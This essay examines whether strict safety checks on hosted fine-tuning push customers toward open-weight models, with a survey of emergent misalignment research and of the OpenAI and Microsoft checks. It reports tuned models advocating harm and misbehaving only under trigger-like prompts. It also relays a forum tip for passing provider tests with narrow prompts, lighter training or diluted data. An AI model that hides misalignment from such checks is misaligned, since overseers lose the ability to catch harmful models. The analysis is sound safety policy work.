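# Whether strict checks on hosted fine-tuning push customers to open-weight models

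## Emergent misalignment and the three ways to fine-tune a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. A hospital, for example, might tune a language model to write discharge letters in its own format. Companies that keep their models closed can sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer pays to use the result. The company can also impose provider checks, which are the data screening and model tests that a fine-tune must pass before anyone may use it. These checks might catch emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour that a model shows on unrelated questions after training on a narrow task.

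One objection to strict checks is that a refused customer can turn to an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Suppose a firm wants a model that picks out violent threats in messages to a helpline. A closed service refuses the job because the training file is full of threats, so the firm trains an open-weight model on the same file. The refusal has not prevented the training, and no outside company now sees the training data or tests the resulting model.

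Refusals like Monday's do happen. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a job that failed because the data tripped a check for violence. Ayala's organisation already had permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models, and it could not drop the flagged lines because its classifier needed them. The post is not evidence that customers go on to make Tuesday's move, which has to be shown separately.

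Displacement is a move to open-weight tuning that would not have happened without provider checks. A firm that leaves because open models cost less does not count, and neither does someone who wants a harmful model and never meant to show a provider the data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Their makers had reason to prefer open weights even if closed services had lax checks.

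Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* makes a related but broader argument. The law firm holds that safeguards at the vendor's boundary "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". Its example is an attack in which the attacker's operator had switched off the restrictions while the defender's tools still had them. The fine-tuning objection concerns ordinary customers who were subject to the vendor's rules and left, unlike this attacker, who was never subject to them.

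### What training changes

A language model computes its answers from its weights, billions of numbers set by training. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights using a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the customer wants. The training program works through the file in batches. For each batch, it measures how probable the model makes the wanted answers, then shifts the weights slightly to make them more probable. The whole process can be short. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) made 43 adjustments when they tuned open-weight models on 5,400 code examples in batches of 128. Every five adjustments they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, so that they could later see when its behaviour changed.

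Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a d-by-d weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by d), and the tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. With d = 4,096 and r = 32 (the rank Schreiber and Goldstein used), B and A together hold 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers, one sixty-fourth of the 16.8 million in W. LoRA matters to the objection because it lets firms tune a large open model even if they could never afford to train one.

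### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The count comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's reproduction of the work. None of the requests asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warnings. When the team then asked the tuned model about matters unrelated to programming, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts other answers that told users to electrocute themselves or advocated the eradication of humanity.

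When Betley and colleagues tuned the model on secure code instead, the broad misalignment did not appear, so neither tuning in itself nor training on code explains it. They also found no broad misalignment after tuning on an "educational" version of the file, which still contained insecure code but had the user request it for teaching purposes. These results suggested that the model had learned something about the character of an assistant who sabotages people without telling them. Dubiński and colleagues have since complicated that interpretation by showing that GPT-4.1 tuned on the educational file does misbehave if the test question contains cues from the training prompts.

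Researchers usually measure the effect by having a second model score each answer from 0 to 100, separately for coherence and alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 on coherence and below 30 on alignment. The tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight free-form questions and about 6% of the time on 48 questions that the original team had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein, who report both figures, point out that the team chose the eight after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour.

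The 6% is therefore the better guide to how widely misalignment spreads, while the 20% is closer to a rate on questions that tend to elicit it. Schreiber and Goldstein reran the eight questions on GPT-4o and got 7.5% for the insecure-code model against 0.2% for the secure-code one. Their results varied greatly by question. Asked for its one wish, the insecure-code model averaged 65.9% on alignment against 98.0% for the control, but on a user's complaint about her husband the gap was about two points. Domingues and colleagues add that such rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, and can conflate misalignment with a loss of ability. The gap between the insecure-code model and its control has held up well, but any single percentage is less reliable.

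Few customers would submit a file of deliberately insecure code, but other material can also cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues generated wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and every such file misaligned GPT-4o more than the insecure code did. (They used a stricter grader and 44 prompts, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 20% or the 6%.) Subtle errors, which are harder to spot by eye, did slightly more harm than cartoonish ones. These files were synthetic and deliberately wrong. With data written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. How often a real customer's file would do this remains an open question.

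Testing the finished model can also miss misalignment that appears only under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, as in the training file, the figure was 25.0%. A provider that asked only the standard questions would have released that model. Misses like this lower the catch rate, which is the share of broadly misaligned tunes submitted to a provider that its checks stop.

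### Three routes

In hosted closed tuning, the service in the opening example, a customer fine-tunes a closed model on its provider's servers and never holds the weights. Customers can instead tune an open-weight model in two ways. In managed open-weight tuning, a company supplies the hardware and software. In self-run tuning, the customer uses hardware it owns or rents, with no provider in between.

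| Route | Who holds the weights | Who sees the training data | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed tuning | The provider | The provider and the customer | The provider |
| Managed open-weight tuning | The service company, and the customer if the service allows downloads | The service company and the customer | The service company for the copy it runs; the customer for a downloaded one |
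| Self-run tuning | The customer | The customer | The customer, until copies spread |

Providers have never offered hosted fine-tuning for every closed model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists four tunable models at OpenAI (GPT-4.1, its two smaller versions and the reasoning model o4-mini) and five Gemini models at Google, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The provider also has full control over the tuned model. One customer posted the log of a GPT-4.1 mini job in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI's system validated the files in seven seconds, trained for about 47 minutes, created the tuned model, and only then began to test it against the company's usage policies. The test crashed three times from an internal error, and the job ended as failed although the model already existed.

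The provider keeps that control after release. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, a tuned model runs only until OpenAI retires its base model, and customers' tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano will shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve tuning, with the last new jobs on 6 January 2027. A provider that discovered a misaligned model among those its customers had tuned could shut it down in the same way.

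Self-run tuning has no such switch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw it, while open weights spread quickly and irreversibly and nobody can monitor them centrally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes closed providers as having greater control and monitoring, and the safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove. It adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove them.

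Statements like these fit managed tuning less well. A managed service has the customer's file on its machines and often runs the finished model too, so it can check both, though whether it does depends on its terms. To a customer, managed tuning can look much like a closed provider's tuning service. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, put the same insecure and secure code files through OpenAI's tuning service for two GPT models and through Tinker, a managed service, for two open-weight Qwen models, and the insecure file lowered alignment in all four. A customer who leaves a closed provider for a managed service may still face checks, only from a different company. The objection is strongest for customers who run the training themselves.

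### The objection as a chain

For strict checks to backfire through displacement, each of the following has to be true.

1. The checks are a burden, in money, delay or refused work, that a customer would go out of its way to avoid.
2. An open-weight model exists that does the customer's job well enough.
3. The customer can afford to switch.
4. Customers do switch, and the checks are the reason.
5. The data that would have misaligned the closed model misaligns the open one as well.
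6. People do less about it there, with fewer tests, less monitoring and no outsider able to switch the model off.

The objection fails if any step in it is false, but the consequences depend on which step. If customers leave for lower prices or better models, the checks aren't the cause. If the open model learns the task from the same file without becoming broadly harmful, the move has made the customer safer by accident, which is an argument for strict checks.

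The six conditions tend to hold or fail together, which makes the argument somewhat stronger than their number suggests. A firm whose engineers already run open models knows which one suits the job, can switch cheaply and has little patience with refusals. Multiplying six separately estimated probabilities would therefore understate how often such a firm switches. A small company with no machine-learning staff may fail to meet several of the conditions at once.

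A count of customers who leave for open-weight models overstates the danger to the extent that those customers have clean data. Customers complain of false blocks, in which a provider refuses a harmless dataset or tuned model. *Fine-tuning blocked* describes a file that was refused as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini, although the same file had been accepted for GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's own moderation model had flagged none of it. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 complains that examples of a specialised programming language were flagged as harassment. Outsiders cannot verify either account. If both are right and both customers moved to open weights, the provider would lose business and the customers would lose time, but they would not carry any emergent misalignment to open-weight models.

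A count of refusals has the opposite defect, because it leaves out customers who avoid the checks by going to open-weight models before submitting anything. The checks would have stopped some of these customers' data and passed the rest.

The critic may underestimate what the last two links must establish. Without checks, the provider would have released a misaligned closed model to a customer with dangerous data. The relevant measure is therefore relative harm, which is the expected harm from tuning an open model on a dataset divided by the expected harm from tuning the closed model on the same dataset. If relative harm is exactly 1 and every customer with dangerous data moves to open weights, the checks leave total harm unchanged. Strict checks can increase total harm by this route only if relative harm is greater than 1.

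## What provider checks demand, and what a refused customer can do

OpenAI tunes its own models for customers, and Microsoft sells tuning of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Both companies screen the training file before training and test the tuned model before releasing it, and a job can fail at either point.

### A job at Microsoft

Suppose the firm that wants to pick out threats to a helpline uploads its file to Azure to tune GPT-4o. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft scans the file during import for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any content exceeds a set severity level, the job fails before training starts. Microsoft then sends the firm a message listing the categories, in this case probably violence, and asks it to fix the data and try again. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job.

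If the file passes, Microsoft trains the model and tests it before the firm can deploy it. The test simulates a conversation with the tuned model and measures how often its answers contain harmful content of the same four kinds. If the rate is too high, Microsoft blocks deployment. It again names the categories and does not charge the firm, even though it has already trained the model. Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* describes how the company runs such tests on customers' applications. A GPT-4o model tuned for the purpose attacks the application with adversarial prompts, and another GPT-4o model rates the risk in the answers from very low to high.

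Money is therefore a small part of the burden at Microsoft. The firm is burdened more by what it cannot change or find out. Microsoft sets the thresholds, and a customer's own content-filter settings don't affect them, which is why Ayala's permission to modify filters did not get the classifier's data through. Microsoft also logs only whether the tuned model can be deployed, which helps confidentiality but means the firm can't see which answers failed.

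A customer whose file fails the first scan may learn a little more. The message Ayala received listed 70 violent items and referred to sample line numbers. The items were in the validation file, which holds examples for measuring the model's progress, so customers have to clean that file as well as the training file. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reports being told the category, violence, but not which rows were at fault. Cohen's training data included dialogue from films and television. A script sent each message to OpenAI's public moderation tool and dropped any conversation that the tool flagged, but the cleaned file failed Microsoft's check in the same way. The script set a very low threshold but never applied it, so it removed only what the tool flagged by default. Cohen complained mostly about the time wasted on cleaning and validating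 data that Microsoft was never going to accept.

### The same job at OpenAI

OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. For the remaining customers, the first check is on the training file. According to OpenAI's error message, which several customers have posted, a file is refused either because too many examples violate OpenAI's usage policies or because the file is an attempt to create outputs that would. Customers can't tell from the message which reason applies or which lines are at fault.

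OpenAI runs safety checks on all tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* lists the 13 categories in which it tests a model after training. Nine cover hate, threatening harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and instructions for illicit acts. The other four cover advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, support for ideologies that break them, and two grades of sensitive data. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail in any one category. The customer can look up which categories failed and add training data aimed at them.

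OpenAI tells customers that training can take from several minutes to hours. One customer posted the log of a GPT-4.1 mini job in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. Training took 47 minutes, and the moderation test took almost as long. OpenAI's system first retried the test after 11 minutes and last retried it half an hour later, but it never reached a verdict. Other customers replied that they had the same trouble with different datasets. *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* records similar crashes in the hate, illicit and sexual categories.

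Repeated failures with no usable explanation might push firms to another platform, though few will switch over a single lost morning. After each failure, the customer has to guess what to change, train again and wait for another result.

| Check | What the provider examines | What a refused customer learns | Charge after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, before training | Training and validation files, in four harm categories | The categories, sometimes with a count and line numbers | None |
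| Microsoft, after training | Answers in a simulated conversation, in the same four categories | The categories | None |
| OpenAI, before training | The training file, against its usage policies | Two possible grounds, without the lines at fault | No rule in the guide |
| OpenAI, after training | The tuned model's answers, in 13 categories | The categories | No rule in the guide |

### What the tests measure

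Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI documents a test for broad misalignment on questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Microsoft checks that data for four kinds of harmful content, then checks the model's answers for the same four. OpenAI's list is longer, but it has no category for deception, sabotage or hostility to humanity.

Some broadly misaligned models would probably fail anyway. The insecure-code model that Betley and colleagues made praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, and OpenAI has categories for hate, support of prohibited ideologies and prohibited advice. Whether it fails depends on whether the test prompts elicit such answers.

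The checks may well miss emergent misalignment. OpenAI's test is named "refusals_v3", and a customer in the thread about the crashed job explains that a tuned model must still refuse the requests OpenAI puts to it. If that is right, the test measures whether a model now complies with forbidden requests it used to decline. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by asking harmless questions, such as what the model would wish for. A model could decline every forbidden request and still give a malign answer to a question like that.

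In research on emergent misalignment, Costa and Vicente used OpenAI's own tuning service to lower the alignment of two GPT models with the insecure-code file. Unless OpenAI had waived its checks, the file and both models passed them, which shows that a misaligned model can get through, though a couple of research runs are too few to estimate a catch rate. OpenAI advises customers to evaluate tuned models themselves. Its tool for this, the Evals platform, will shut down on 30 November 2026, more than a month before the last tuning jobs, and OpenAI points customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

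Today's checks therefore mostly inconvenience customers whose data would not cause emergent misalignment. A violence filter stops the helpline firm but would let through a file of confident but wrong advice on car maintenance, although Wang and colleagues found that such a file misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did. So customers' complaints about existing checks are weak evidence of how they would react to strict tests for misalignment. Such tests could replace some of the content screening, which might make approval easier for the helpline firm, or they could be added to it.

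### Refusals that customers dispute

Customers often try to prove that their data are clean by running them through OpenAI's public moderation tool. The customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* did this for every example, and OpenAI still refused the file. The customer says in one place that the tool flagged nothing and in another that it flagged hardly anything. The customer asked whether OpenAI used a stricter filter for fine-tuning or a hidden limit on the total risk across a file. The only reply came from someone with the same problem.

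In *Fine-tuning blocked*, OpenAI accepted the customer's file for GPT-3.5 but refused it for GPT-4.1 mini and every other GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model. A more sensitive scan, with a threshold of 0.001, had found nothing wrong with the file. If the account is accurate, OpenAI screens files more strictly for its newer models, and a customer can run into the checks just by upgrading.

Neither case shows that a block was mistaken. The moderation tool rates the content of each example, while OpenAI's error message also covers what the file would train the model to produce. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code file would pass a scan for hate or violence because its answers are just code. Harmless data should pass such a scan, but so should some of the data that cause emergent misalignment.

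*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* provides better evidence of a false block. A customer fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on data analysis questions paired with plans for answering them, and the model failed OpenAI's test. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had previously passed, using the same random seed and settings, and that model failed too. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, and customers might need to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job. The fault was apparently OpenAI's, so a firm that had switched to an open-weight model on the day of the refusal would have done so because of a temporary bug.

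Chance could also turn a pass into a failure. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently on two runs of the same test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) studies this problem in 150 tuned checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. It examines, among other things, whether a safety score repeats when nothing has changed, and whether it stays about the same after a trivial change such as a new random seed in training. If scores vary much, a model near a pass threshold could pass one month and fail the next under identical rules. That would frustrate customers like the one who replied in *Fine-tuning blocked* that nobody can invest time and money in a dataset only to have it blocked a month later.

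These cases show what kinds of failure occur, but not how common they are. People whose jobs run smoothly rarely post about it, and neither company's documentation gives a refusal rate.

### Four groups of customers

Customers fall into four groups once they stop resubmitting. The first group passes on the first attempt, and it includes customers whose misaligned models the checks missed. The second passes after making changes, the third remains wrongly blocked, and the fourth remains rightly blocked.

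Some customers who pass after rework have fixed their data, but others have only made the problem harder to detect. In the thread about the crashed job, a customer suggests training for fewer passes or at a lower learning rate, so that the model changes less, and using a very specific system prompt that the provider's test is unlikely to resemble. The tuned behaviour would then tend to appear in the customer's application but not in the test. Such a prompt is a sensible way to keep a narrow skill narrow when the data is harmless, but with dangerous data it could hide the misalignment from the provider's test. Diluting a bad file with ordinary chat until it passes carries the same risk, as Dubiński and colleagues' experiment showed.

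If a model has stopped refusing forbidden requests, the obvious remedy is to add training examples in which it refuses them. The customer warns that OpenAI's scan of the training file may reject those examples because they have to contain the forbidden requests.

Falsely blocked customers have harmless data but can't accept any of the changes that would get it through the checks. Ayala probably belongs in this group, because a classifier that must recognise violence needs violent examples. Cohen is harder to place, because film dialogue may break a content rule without making a model broadly harmful. The refusal would then be correct under Microsoft's rules but a false block if judged only by the risk of misalignment. Rightly blocked customers are those whose data would have produced a harmful model. Early leavers fall outside the four groups because they never submit anything.

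### Six responses to a refusal

A refused customer can fix the data, prompt a stronger closed model, try another closed host, tune an open-weight model through a managed service, tune one itself, or give up. Only the two open-weight options count as displacement.

Larger training files take more work to repair. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 well-made examples, which someone can reread in an afternoon. If the file has thousands of examples and the refusal gives no line numbers, the customer has to bisect the file or guess which examples to fix. OpenAI customers also have little time left to use a model tuned on a repaired file. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI announced on 14 October that it will remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions three months later, along with every model tuned from them. A model tuned in the first days of January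 2027 would run for less than two weeks.

Prompting a stronger model means putting the instructions, and perhaps some examples, into each request without changing the weights. OpenAI is already steering customers this way by recommending untuned models as replacements for tuned ones, such as GPT-5.4 nano for a tuned GPT-4.1 nano. For the models being retired in January, it recommends GPT-6 Luna. Digital Matters describes Luna as cheaper per token than any of them, but Luna reasons before it answers, which can raise the bill and slow the response. OpenAI recommends tuning for jobs such as classification and output in a fixed format, but a newer model may handle both with a good prompt.

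A customer who chooses prompting also stays under the provider's supervision. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. It warns an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests, and cuts off its access if the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days. OpenAI applies these checks mainly to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so they cannot replace a test for misalignment. But with prompting, the customer's file does not change the model, so it cannot cause emergent misalignment through training.

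Another closed host may accept what the last one refused. Tessl, a software company, reports that enterprise customers can still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Cohen's experience suggests that companies' filters differ, since Microsoft refused data that OpenAI's public tool had cleared. Dangerous data could also get through at a laxer provider, and the stricter one would then have lost a customer with no gain in safety. That is a problem with uneven checks, but the new host still holds the weights and can shut the model down, so the switch isn't displacement to open-weight models.

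A refused customer may not need a new supplier to get managed tuning of an open-weight model. Microsoft offers tuning of both OpenAI's models and open ones on its Foundry platform, so a customer refused for GPT-4o could try an open model there. Whether this avoids the checks depends on whether the service also applies them to open-weight tunes. Customers who run the tuning themselves don't need a provider to accept their file, but they must supply the hardware and the skill.

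A customer can also give up, which is the only one of the six responses that leaves it with no model for the job. This is the intended result if the customer was rightly blocked, but a customer blocked by mistake loses a useful product and no harm is prevented. Giving up is also hard to observe, because a firm that drops a project has little reason to announce it, while one that moves to an open-weight model may publish the result. Comparing known moves with known refusals would therefore make displacement look more common than it is.

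## How the models that can be tuned compare in capability

A customer who is refused fine-tuning will move to an open-weight model only if one does the job well enough. The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, but that often-quoted gap doesn't settle whether a customer will switch, because providers mostly don't let customers tune their best closed models. A firm that needs tuning has to compare the open models with the closed models a provider will tune, which may be more than a year old. A firm that could manage without tuning can instead compare a tuned open model with the best closed model given a good prompt.

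### How far open models trail the frontier

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, rather than its Intelligence Index, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. For each major open model, the lag at release is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat the open model's score and the day the open model's weights became public.

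Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. Raschka put the lag at 93 days on 3 December, which includes the 29 days since the release. Amazon Ergo, the leading open model from the United States, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, up from 175 at its release two days earlier.

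A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so it looks smallest just after a release. Even at release, the lag has not narrowed steadily since 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, and the latest two models were 64 and 175 days behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) contains two other estimates. One comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The gap on that index averages eight points, or about four months, but was five points on 1 September 2026.

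Mozilla calculated the other estimate, a lag of 4.4 months, from data by METR, an organisation that estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Mozilla estimates that the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models should then handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can.

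Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The forecast is sensitive to these rates, since catching up would take nearly two years if closed models doubled every 4.5 months. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction.

The estimates differ mainly because Raschka compares particular models on a particular day, Epoch averages over many releases, and Mozilla compares two trends in task length. Mozilla's report also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but customers can't use those, so the public gap is what matters to them. All of these estimates fall between two and six months.

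Even so, the lag may not affect the job a firm has in mind. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that neither can do tasks that take more than twelve. A person can decide in seconds whether a message to a helpline contains a threat, so by that estimate both kinds of model could do it.

### Which closed models customers can tune

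The newest models OpenAI offered for public fine-tuning were the GPT-4.1 family and the reasoning model o4-mini, all from April 2025. It never added a GPT-5 model. OpenAI has scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down in October 2026, which leaves GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for the existing customers who are still allowed to fine-tune.

Microsoft has a longer list of OpenAI models. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* included GPT-5 in May 2026, but only for reinforcement fine-tuning. In this method, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, which the insecure-code experiment used, the model learns to imitate example answers instead. A firm with a file of examples would therefore have to build a grader before it could tune GPT-5. It would also need approval, since Microsoft's *Showing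 tag results for reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the service as "gated GA" (general availability behind a gate).

Microsoft has also kept much older models open to tuning. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) said that current customers could keep training both models, and claimed that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions. If this vendor's claim is roughly right, many customers are content to tune a model from 2024.

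Google offers the newest tunable closed models. It made supervised tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash and the smaller 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite on 19 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The November entries for three new Gemini 4 models (Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) list their features at length but don't mention tuning.

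| Seller | Closed model | Version or release date | Main tuning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | Supervised, existing customers only |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | Supervised, current customers only |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | Supervised, current customers only |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April 2025 | Supervised |
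| Microsoft | o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Reinforcement |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Reinforcement, gated |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Supervised |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Supervised |

Google made tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash generally available five months after releasing the model. Anyone with the hardware can start tuning an open model the day its weights come out, so a five-month delay for a closed model can cancel out an open model's lag of three or four months. The date for Gemini 3.5 Flash comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, and the date for 3.8 Flash from iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026).

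Some customers want a stronger tunable model than Google offers. In *Request*, Austin asked Google for access to tune Gemini 3.1. Another customer, who runs tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro for a Korean document-editing service, replied that without a newer Gemini to tune, they would have to start a "painful process" of moving to other platforms. That customer was complaining about the choice of models, so a move would not count as displacement.

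### Are open-weight models now ahead?

Raschka's dates are enough to rank most of the models in the table against the leading open ones, even without a score for each. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, so no publicly available closed model had reached its score of 337 before 1 September 2026. Any closed model released before that date must therefore score lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro on this index. Ergo was 177 days behind, so any closed model released before 9 June must score lower than Ergo too.

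Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on 19 May, and every OpenAI model in the table is older, so the two leading open models are ahead of them all. GPT-4o, the model that Betley and colleagues tuned on insecure code, had already fallen behind by the time DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek-R1 had a lag of 130 days, which means no closed model had reached its score before 12 September 2024, and Microsoft's tunable version of GPT-4o dates from 6 August 2024.

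The argument also applies to companies outside the table. Tessl reported that customers can tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and Mistral may offer tuning of its own closed models. Any closed model from before September would rank below Kimi K3.1 Pro, whichever company offers it.

The argument doesn't apply to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out one day too late. It probably scores below 337, because Google builds its Flash models for speed and low cost, but the dates can't prove this. The dates also show only the order of the models, so GPT-5 could be far behind Ergo or close to it.

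Open models now exceed nearly every closed model that customers can tune in general capability. That removes one obstacle to switching, but a customer may not be able to use the leading open models.

Hardware is one limit on how capable a customer's open model can be. According to Mozilla, the best open model that runs on a single server scores 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below it. A small firm that tunes an open model on one graphics processor may get a model weaker than GPT-5, or even GPT-4.1.

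A managed service can solve the hardware problem, but customers can tune only the models it offers. Microsoft listed four models under its open-source options: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. None is among the current leaders. If Microsoft refused the helpline firm's data for GPT-4.1, the firm would probably have to find another supplier to tune one of the strongest open models.

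Licences are less of an obstacle. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, lists their licence terms. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, and Qwen and gpt-oss use the similar Apache 2.0, so firms can modify all three and sell the result. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has a custom licence under which companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold. GLM-5.3 requires a security review above $10 billion. These terms might affect a large managed service, but few of its customers.

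The index may also be a poor guide to models that a customer has tuned. Leading models score well partly because they reason at length before answering. Google Cloud explains that supervised tuning leaves these intermediate steps out of training, whereas its newer reinforcement tuning trains them directly. In late 2025, Google advised customers to turn reasoning off on tuned models or set it to the lowest level. A tuned Gemini may therefore lack some of the ability the untuned version showed in the tests. The same could happen to an open reasoning model if the customer's training file contains only final answers.

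### Tuning an open model or prompting the best closed one

General scores are an even poorer guide when only one of the models has been tuned, because tuning can make a modest model very good at one job without raising its other scores in the index. A firm needs to know whether the tuned open model handles the firm's inputs as well as an untuned frontier model does with clear instructions and a few examples.

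Google Cloud recommends starting with prompts and tuning only if errors persist. It says tuning works best with about 100 labelled examples or more, on tasks where advanced prompting falls short. Microsoft says tuning gives "higher-quality results than what you can get just from prompt engineering". Both companies sell tuning, and neither backs its advice with test results. Their claims also cover only the gain from tuning a given model, so a customer can't use them to judge whether a tuned open model can beat a stronger closed one.

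OpenAI, which is winding down its tuning service, gives the opposite advice and recommends replacing tuned models with untuned ones. Each company's advice fits what it still wants to sell, and OpenAI publishes no scores for its recommended replacements either.

Comparisons of untuned models offer some indirect evidence. If an open model already matches the best closed one at a kind of work, a customer who tunes it carefully should start from a strong position. Mozilla collected several such results for Kimi K3, most of them from tests that vendors ran:

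- On building website interfaces, Kimi K3 came first in a ranking based on developers' blind votes.
- On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, it scored 88.3 against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
- On FrontierSWE, which uses real software-engineering tickets, it scored 81.2 against 86.6 for Claude Fable 5.

Lambert is more doubtful in his newsletter, Interconnects. He writes that many businesses want to switch to open models but find them too weak on tasks unlike those they were trained on. He also expects companies to choose an open model that is good enough for one task and then keep it, because setting up a new one is costly. These views are compatible, since a tuned open model may do well on the messages a helpline usually gets but fail on a new kind of threat that a stronger model would recognise. Lambert's views are judgements about the market, and he gives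 no measurements.

The helpline firm could find out which model works better for it by testing both on messages held back from training. If each model classifies about 93% of 500 messages correctly, and the firm treats the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about √(2 × 0.93 × 0.07 / 500) = 0.016. A difference of less than about three percentage points could therefore easily be chance. The firm should also count missed threats separately, because if only one message in ten contained a threat, a model could score 90% by never reporting one.

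For a narrow job like this, the firm needs a model that misses few enough threats, and several models may meet that standard without being the best available. If the provider refuses to fine-tune its closed model, the firm can stay as long as prompting that model works well enough, but it has a strong reason to move if only the tuned open model does.

### Who still gains from staying with closed models

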